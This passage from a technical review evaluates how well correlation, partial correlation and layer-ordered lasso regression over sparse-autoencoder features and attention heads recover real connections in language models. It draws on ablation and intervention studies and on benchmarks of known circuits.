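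Noise is especially harmful to partial correlation because the method requires accurate values for the variables it holds fixed. In the chain from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ with correlations of 0.9 between neighbors, adding noise of variance 0.25 to the recorded values of $b$ raises the partial correlation of $a$ and $c$ from zero to 0.46, since holding the noisy $b$ fixed removes only part of the indirect effect. Researchers can record a language model's activations exactly, but an SAE feature may still be a noisy measure of the quantity the model uses.

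The advantage of partial correlation held on six further datasets. It was largest in a network with fewer connections per neuron, where averaged partial correlation had an AUPRC of 0.32 and Pearson correlation 0.07. Sutera and colleagues caution that their full entry, tuned over 145 submissions, clearly overfits the simulator. They expect the simpler version to work equally well on new data.

The challenge scored each direction separately, so even an undirected graph with exactly the right connections would not get a perfect score. On one network, it would get an AUPRC of 0.79. In a feed-forward network, this problem doesn't arise because the layer order gives the direction of each connection.

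### When strong connections mislead

Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete reported the main evidence against these methods in 2020. They simulated recurrent networks, in which neurons influence one another in loops, and tried to infer the connections from the neurons' activity. Even with unlimited data from every neuron, sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not directly connected.

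The errors arise when the model used for inference differs from the network's real dynamics, as it nearly always does outside a simulation. Strong connections make the errors worse because they produce large correlations between unconnected neurons, which the model must cancel almost exactly to avoid inferring false links. When connections are weak, these correlations are small and a slightly wrong model causes little error. Das and Fiete suggest that recording while an outside input suppresses the network's activity might reduce the bias.

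A transformer has no loops within one forward pass, but its residual stream can create strong correlations, and a linear regression still does not match how it computes. More tokens will therefore not remove this kind of error.

### The same wires in a feed-forward network

A trained feed-forward network shares some difficulties with these test systems, including many variables, much shared input and some unrecorded causes. It differs in that it normally adds no independent noise, and its wiring is known. Text is also plentiful, so reducing sampling error, the graphical lasso's main advantage in these tests, matters less.

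The direction of influence makes a larger difference. The FSL Course's *Resting-State fMRI* (2026) teaches that "a direct connection exists" between two nodes if their partial correlation is not zero. This rule works for the tree circuit, but it fails if the same connections carry influence in only one direction.

Suppose that the four outer nodes of the ungrounded hub act on that hub, and that this hub and the other four outer nodes act on the second hub. Every effect has a strength of 1, and every node has independent noise of variance 1. The table counts the false links that remain, given exact covariances, when the cutoff is just low enough to keep all nine true ones:

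| Method | Circuit, influence both ways | Feed-forward network, influence one way |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal correlation | 6 | 4 |
| Partial correlation given all others | 0 | 16 |
| Regression on earlier nodes only | No order to use | 0 |

The four false links from marginal correlation join the first hub's outer nodes to the second hub, which they affect only through the first hub. The 16 false links from partial correlation join pairs of nodes that act on the same hub, and each pair has a partial correlation of −0.5. A researcher who used the circuit to choose a method would pick partial correlation, which is the worst of the three methods for the feed-forward network.

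## Tests on trained networks

Researchers can check a graph of a trained network by reading the network's weights, or by changing one feature and running the network again. Few have used either method to check individual edges. Most published tests are of groups of features, and a group can be right even if many of the edges inside it are wrong.

### Attention-head correlations and weights

Li and colleagues compared their correlation graphs of attention heads directly with the weights. A head uses "queries" and "keys" to decide which tokens to attend to, and "values" to determine what information to move from them. The output of an earlier head $A$ can enter all three in a later head $B$, so they added up three matrix norms:

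$$\|W_{OV}^A W_{QK}^B\| + \|W_{OV}^A (W_{QK}^B)^T\| + \|W_{OV}^A W_{OV}^B\|.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ turns what a head reads into what it writes, $W_{QK}$ determines where it attends, and each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then correlated these totals with the activation correlations across all pairs of heads in different layers.

The two hardly agree. The overall correlation is 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M. Agreement varies with depth. From the first third of the layers to the last, it falls from 0.17 to 0.01 in Llama and from 0.40 to −0.07 in Pythia. In GPT-2 Small it rises instead, to 0.20 in both the middle and the last third.

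The overall figure can be near zero even when weights and correlations agree at each depth. Suppose two pairs of early heads have weights of 1 and 2 and correlations of 0.3 and 0.4, while two pairs of late heads have weights of 3 and 4 and correlations of 0.1 and 0.2. Weights and correlations agree perfectly within each group, but across all four pairs their correlation is −0.6. Even so, the best figure in the three models is 0.40, so weights account for only 16% of the variation in the correlations.

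Low agreement doesn't prove that the correlation graph is wrong, because the norms are also a poor measure of influence. They measure how strongly one head could affect another, and a head with large weights gets a large norm with nearly every other head. They also include effects that a same-token correlation can't detect, because $A$'s output usually enters the keys or values of $B$ at an earlier token than the one where $B$ writes its result. Only the effect through the queries always occurs within one token. Li and colleagues also reduce each head's output to its length, so two outputs of equal length in opposite directions get the same value.

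Their "partial correlation" also controls for much less than the partial correlation from a precision matrix, because it removes only the effect of the residual stream's length. Their formula takes that length at layer 0, apparently before any head has added to the stream, so it can't remove the effect of one head on two others. Controlling for all the other heads in GPT-2 Small would have taken only one inversion of a 144-by-144 matrix, and the 100,000 tokens they recorded are more than enough for that.

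### Clusters and the roles of known heads

Correlation clusters did better when Li and colleagues compared them with a known circuit. GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" after the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 attention heads and used interventions to sort them into seven roles. Li and colleagues clustered all 144 of the model's heads by their correlations on ordinary text and checked whether the clusters matched those roles.

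The main score is normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if a head's cluster gives no information about its role and 1 if each determines the other. The clusters scored 0.41 with plain correlations and 0.37 with the stream's length removed. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.05. Shuffling the role labels among the 26 heads is a fairer baseline, because some agreement arises by chance with so few heads and so many roles. Shuffling gives about 0.17, and both 0.41 and 0.37 are significantly higher.

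Depth may explain the match, though. The heads that detect repeated names are in layers 0 to 3, the "induction" heads are in layers 5 and 6, and all 13 heads that act directly on the predicted name are in layers 9 to 11. Grouping the heads by which third of the 12 layers they are in, without using activations, gives an NMI of 0.57 with the seven roles, which is higher than either score from correlations. Shuffling labels among all 26 heads doesn't control for depth, because it moves roles between early and late layers.

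A second score, purity, is the share of the 26 heads that lie in the most common cluster for their role. It was 0.85 and 0.81, compared with 0.70 with random weights. But a single cluster containing every head would score 1, and the equal thirds score 0.88.

The correlations may still contain information about the heads' roles beyond what depth provides. Testing this would require shuffling labels only among heads at similar depths.

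Li and colleagues controlled for depth in Llama-3.1-8B. The 32 heads in each of its layers form eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share their key and value weights. Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that heads in the same group would tend to fall in the same correlation cluster. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads did, compared with 68.5% after shuffling heads within each layer. This is good evidence that the clusters reflect the model's organization, but it isn't evidence of influence, since heads in one layer run in parallel.

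### Modules that change a model's answers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested correlation groups by intervention. They used Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 SAE features per layer, and built a separate graph for each prompt. A typical prompt gives three examples of countries and their capitals, then ends with "The capital city of China is". The graph takes four steps:

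1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Join two features in neighboring layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
3. Remove features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus.
4. Treat each connected component of the remaining graph as a module.

Such a prompt has only about 30 tokens, which makes the correlation close to a yes-or-no test. If two features fire only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly they fire. If one also fires equally strongly on a second token, the correlation drops to about 0.7 and the edge disappears. A module for China is therefore roughly the set of features, across many layers, that fire on "China" and nowhere else in the prompt.

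Deng and colleagues first set all the features of a module to zero. For most prompts, only a few modules had a large effect on the output. Without its China module, the model's top answers to the question about China's capital were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. They then suppressed one module while amplifying another, to make the model answer as if the prompt had asked about a different concept (Nigeria instead of China, say), a different relation (language instead of capital), or both. The table gives the success rates.

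| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Forms of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These effects are large, at least for countries and translation, and a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, gave similar results on the country questions. The modules were also fairly specific. With the country modules suppressed, accuracy was still 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. The verb modules were less specific, since suppressing them cut accuracy on country facts to 73%.

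These interventions don't test the edges between features. They use only the list of features in a module, so any other set of edges that produced the same list would have had the same success rate. The experiment also doesn't establish that correlation was needed to find the list. Deng and colleagues compared each country module with its single most influential feature, which had success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% in the three kinds of change. This comparison shows the advantage of using several features over one. A better control would use the same number of features, chosen only because they are active on the word "China".

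Deng and colleagues also picked the modules partly by hand, using different rules for different tasks. For translation and verbs, they merged several modules because no single one worked well enough. The success rates therefore apply to selected modules, not to a typical connected component. Still, from a few prompts, the method found groups that control a model's answers, which is enough to make it useful for deciding where to intervene.

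### Single edges and single ablations

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues came closest to testing individual edges in an older paper, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024). They built graphs of GPT-2 Small from SAEs with 24,576 features in each of 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every pair of features in neighboring layers, more than six billion pairs.

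The researchers used Pearson correlation and three measures that depend only on whether each feature is on, meaning that it reached at least 20% of its highest activation. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is on when the earlier one is. Necessity is how often the earlier feature is on when the later one is. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens where both features are on, divided by the number where at least one is.

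These measures can disagree sharply when one feature is much rarer than the other. In the earlier example, the common "place name" feature is on whenever the rare "Dallas" feature is, but their on-off correlation is only 0.095. With "Dallas" in the earlier layer, sufficiency is 1, while necessity and Jaccard similarity are both 0.01.

Many of the strongest edges connected features that were nearly copies of each other. A feature for the word "panic" had a match in every layer from the first to the seventh, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. Most features had no such copy. When a match required a correlation of at least 0.95, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared from one layer to the next, and about 80% did in later layers.

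Balcells and colleagues then checked a sample of edges by ablation. For each measure and each of the 11 pairs of neighboring layers, they divided the similarity scores into ten equal ranges and drew 10 feature pairs from each range, for a total of 1,100 pairs per measure. For each pair, they set the earlier feature to zero, left the other features and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, and recorded the average change in the later feature.

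This measures direct influence relative to the chosen set of features, because no recorded feature lies between two neighboring layers and features within a layer can't affect one another. The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures. Balcells and colleagues call the measures "at least weak indicators" of causal effect, with Jaccard similarity the weakest.

The near copies could account for much of that trend, since removing a feature also removes the copy that the residual stream carries into the next layer. Edges between near copies are the easiest to get right. Edges with a correlation of 0.4 are harder, and an average effect doesn't show how many of them link features with no influence between them. The effects are in raw units of activation, so pairs that fire often or strongly contribute more to the average.

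A graph built from these scores can also miss edges. Balcells and colleagues set all scores below 0.1 to zero, which removes every negative correlation and therefore most evidence that one feature inhibits another. Rare features are hard to assess even without this cutoff. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of feature pairs were active together at most 10 times in 10 million tokens.

Ablating one feature at a time can also understate influence. Suppose a later feature fires if either of two earlier features is on, and those two always fire together. Removing either one leaves the later feature on, so neither appears to influence it, although removing both would switch it off. A fair test of redundant features like these has to ablate them together.

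### Conditional graphs within a layer

*Network Learning for Neural Model Interpretability* (Naik, Jain and Muis, 2019), a student project, applied the nodewise lasso to the 32 hidden neurons of small text classifiers. The method produced groups with recognizable themes, such as negative words in film reviews, but the groups were not consistent between networks trained from different random starting points.

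The 2026 workshop paper *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applies the same method to SAE features of Google's Gemma models. It describes graphs that are sparse, stable when the text is resampled, and organized into groups of related features. Neither decoder cosines nor plain correlations explain these graphs well.

A preliminary experiment on one layer of Gemma 2 27B, with about 131,000 SAE features, shows in detail how such a pipeline works:

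1. Record activations on random passages of web text.
2. Correlate the features, discard correlations that could easily be chance, and keep a limited number of candidate neighbors for each feature.
3. Regress each feature on its candidates with a lasso penalty.
4. Keep an edge only if each feature selects the other.
5. Repeat on 30 random samples. For each sample, also run the pipeline on shuffled data, in which the activations of every feature are in random order.

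The shuffled runs give an estimate of how many edges would appear by chance:

| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Nearly all the edges that appear at least once could be noise, but of the 57,047 that appear at least twice, 3.5% are expected to be due to chance. The 302 edges that appear every time connect 227 features. Some of these features form small groups with clear themes, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be". Many of the smallest groups are duplicates of one feature.

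The 3.5% estimate covers only edges between features with no relationship at all, because shuffling each feature separately makes all the features independent. A stable edge very likely reflects a real dependence, but an unrecorded topic could produce one as reliably as direct influence could.

Requiring an edge to appear in all 30 samples can also exclude edges involving features that have near copies. If two near copies predict a third feature equally well, the lasso may select one in some samples and the other in the rest. Neither edge then appears in all 30, even though the third feature depends on the pair.

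The correlation screen also discards direct links hidden by cancellation, so the lasso cannot find them. The workshop paper instead screens by support, the set of tokens on which a feature is active. This could keep some pairs that a correlation screen would drop, but it could still miss features that inhibit each other, since they may never be active on the same token.

All the features in the preliminary experiment came from one layer, so no edge in its graph can represent one feature influencing another. The experiment also included no interventions. Such a graph can still identify features that belong together or duplicate one another, which would help a researcher decide which features to ablate as a group.

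The workshop paper's comparison with plain correlations has a similar limit. A conditional graph should differ from a correlation graph because it drops mediated links and adds links between features with a common effect, so finding a difference is not evidence that the conditional graph is closer to the network's wiring. The paper also reports that some structure is specific to one of its two text collections (general web text and biology text). The model's weights are the same for both, so edges that change with the text must depend on how features occur together in it.

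### Regression along the layer order

Yin and colleagues tested the approach that worked best in the linear examples, regressing each part of a network only on earlier parts. Their method, CircuitLasso, adds a lasso penalty.

They evaluated it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, each trained to use a known circuit. They chose the 16 main synthetic tasks and one version of the Mary-and-John task. The score is the total number of false and missed edges in the graph.

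The competing methods were two forms of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each edge affects the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the gradient at one point, while EAP-ig averages it over several points between two versions of a prompt. The last column of the table gives the score of a graph with no edges and is not from Yin and colleagues.

| | CircuitLasso | EAP-ig | EAP | No edges |
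|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean errors, all 17 tasks | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.61 | |
| Mean errors, 16 synthetic tasks | 2.35 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| False edges per synthetic task | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Missed edges per synthetic task | 1.90 | 1.65 | 2.23 | 3.31 |
| Average share of true edges found | 40% | 49% | 30% | 0% |
| Mean runtime in seconds | 16.3 | 49.1 | 33.7 | |

Yin and colleagues found that CircuitLasso is nearly as accurate as EAP-ig and takes a third of the time. A version with nonlinear regressions made slightly fewer errors than the linear one, 2.84 on average, but took 3.7 times as long.

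CircuitLasso's accuracy is modest. The synthetic circuits have only two to eight edges, so a method can have a low error count even if it finds few of them. An empty graph has 3.31 errors on average, only one more than CircuitLasso. All of CircuitLasso's false edges came from two of the 16 tasks, and an empty graph would have scored better on both.

The Mary-and-John task also has a large effect on the overall average. Judging from the means, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on it, and plain EAP made about 12. So the ranking was different on this task, the only one in the set that researchers first studied in a real language model.

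Yin and colleagues didn't include a correlation cutoff or partial correlation among the baselines, so it's unclear whether the regression was necessary. With so few true edges per circuit, a simple cutoff might have done as well, or much worse.

### A false edge from averaging over sentences

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to 32,768 SAE features per layer of GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 short English sentences, some grammatical and some not. They regressed each layer's features on those of the previous layer. Several of the resulting paths are plausible. In one, a feature for words ending in "-self" persists from layer 8 to layer 12.

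They also report an edge they consider spurious, from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. They attribute it to bias in the data, where the two concepts often occur in the same sentence, as in "He said that himself was hungry."

The data preparation probably made this error much more likely, because it averaged each feature over all the tokens of a sentence before the regression. In this example, the "-self" feature fires only on "himself", with an activation of 1.35, which becomes 0.17 when averaged over the eight tokens. A feature that fires only on "hungry" also gets a positive average, so the regression's inputs no longer show that the two features fired on different words.

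The effect can be extreme. Suppose 1% of eight-token sentences contain both "himself" and "hungry", the rest contain neither, and each word activates its own feature with a strength of 1. The two features never fire on the same token, so their correlation across tokens is about −0.001, but their sentence averages have a correlation of exactly 1.

Word order can also rule out an influence. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so an activation on one token can affect only that token and later ones. "Himself" comes before "hungry", so a hunger feature that fires on "hungry" can't act on a "-self" feature that fires on "himself". Layer order alone didn't exclude this edge, but tracking token order would have.

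Averaging does let the regression detect effects that attention carries from one word to another. Adding the features of earlier tokens as separate predictors would keep that advantage without mixing up the order, but it would multiply the number of predictors.

Yin and colleagues are also troubled by an edge from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9, since people get hungry before they eat. That order of events isn't a good reason to doubt the edge, because the edge concerns what the network computes, and a model could use the word "ate" to infer that someone was hungry.

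They argue that their graphs are conservative because the penalty removes weak dependencies, whatever their source. But a missing common cause can produce a strong dependency, which the penalty won't remove. They also chose the penalty for the regression linking the last layer to the grammaticality label by finding which value best predicted the labels of new sentences. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed that choosing a penalty this way can let in false edges.

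### Removing features and removing edges

Yin and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuits by intervention, but only feature by feature. They removed features from the model and measured how much of its preference between "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" remained. The circuits did about as well as those from SHIFT, an existing method that selects features by estimating their causal effects.

They also report an "edge ablation", in which they set individual coefficients of the regression to zero. Because this changes the regression and not GPT-2, it shows which edges the linear approximation depends on. Removing an edge from the regression will change its output even if the network has no such edge.

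Another experiment tested whether the method helps remove bias. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies, using training data in which profession and gender were strongly linked. They ranked the SAE features of one layer by their coefficients, identified by hand the ones related to gender, and set those to zero. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 70.8% to 81.5%. SHIFT reached 77.1% and took about eight times as long. Retraining the classifier afterward brought both methods to about 96%. The experiment supports regression as a quick way to select features, but it used a single layer, so it involved no edges between features.

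### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies that used interventions or known circuits tested a correlation cutoff, partial correlation and layer-ordered regression against the same answers. Balcells and colleagues compared correlation with ablations but did not test a conditional method. Yin and colleagues used known circuits but had no correlation baseline. Droste and colleagues ablated tens of thousands of feature combinations in Pythia-160M but compared the results only with cosine similarities between decoder vectors. So no experiment has shown that the advantage of layer-ordered regression in linear examples holds in a language model, where activations are sparse and many causes are missing from the data.

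A test on two neighboring layers would not require much computation. Take the GPT-2 Small SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used. Zeroing one earlier feature on one token reveals its effect on all 24,576 later features at once. Doing this for every earlier feature, on 1,000 tokens where it is active, means recalculating one of the model's 12 blocks about 25 million times. If the attention keys and values of earlier tokens are stored, that is roughly the work of running two million tokens through the whole model. Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million to collect their correlations. (The rarest features would need more text.)

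All three methods could use the same recordings. The regression would predict each later feature from the earlier layer, while the partial correlations would hold all other features in both layers fixed. Each method would rank the pairs, and the ablations would show how many of each method's top 10,000 pairs, for example, have a real effect. Since the ablations cover every pair, they would also show which strong effects each method missed, including inhibition.

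Near copies would need a separate score, because all three methods should find at least some of them, and there are enough of them to make even a poor method look accurate.
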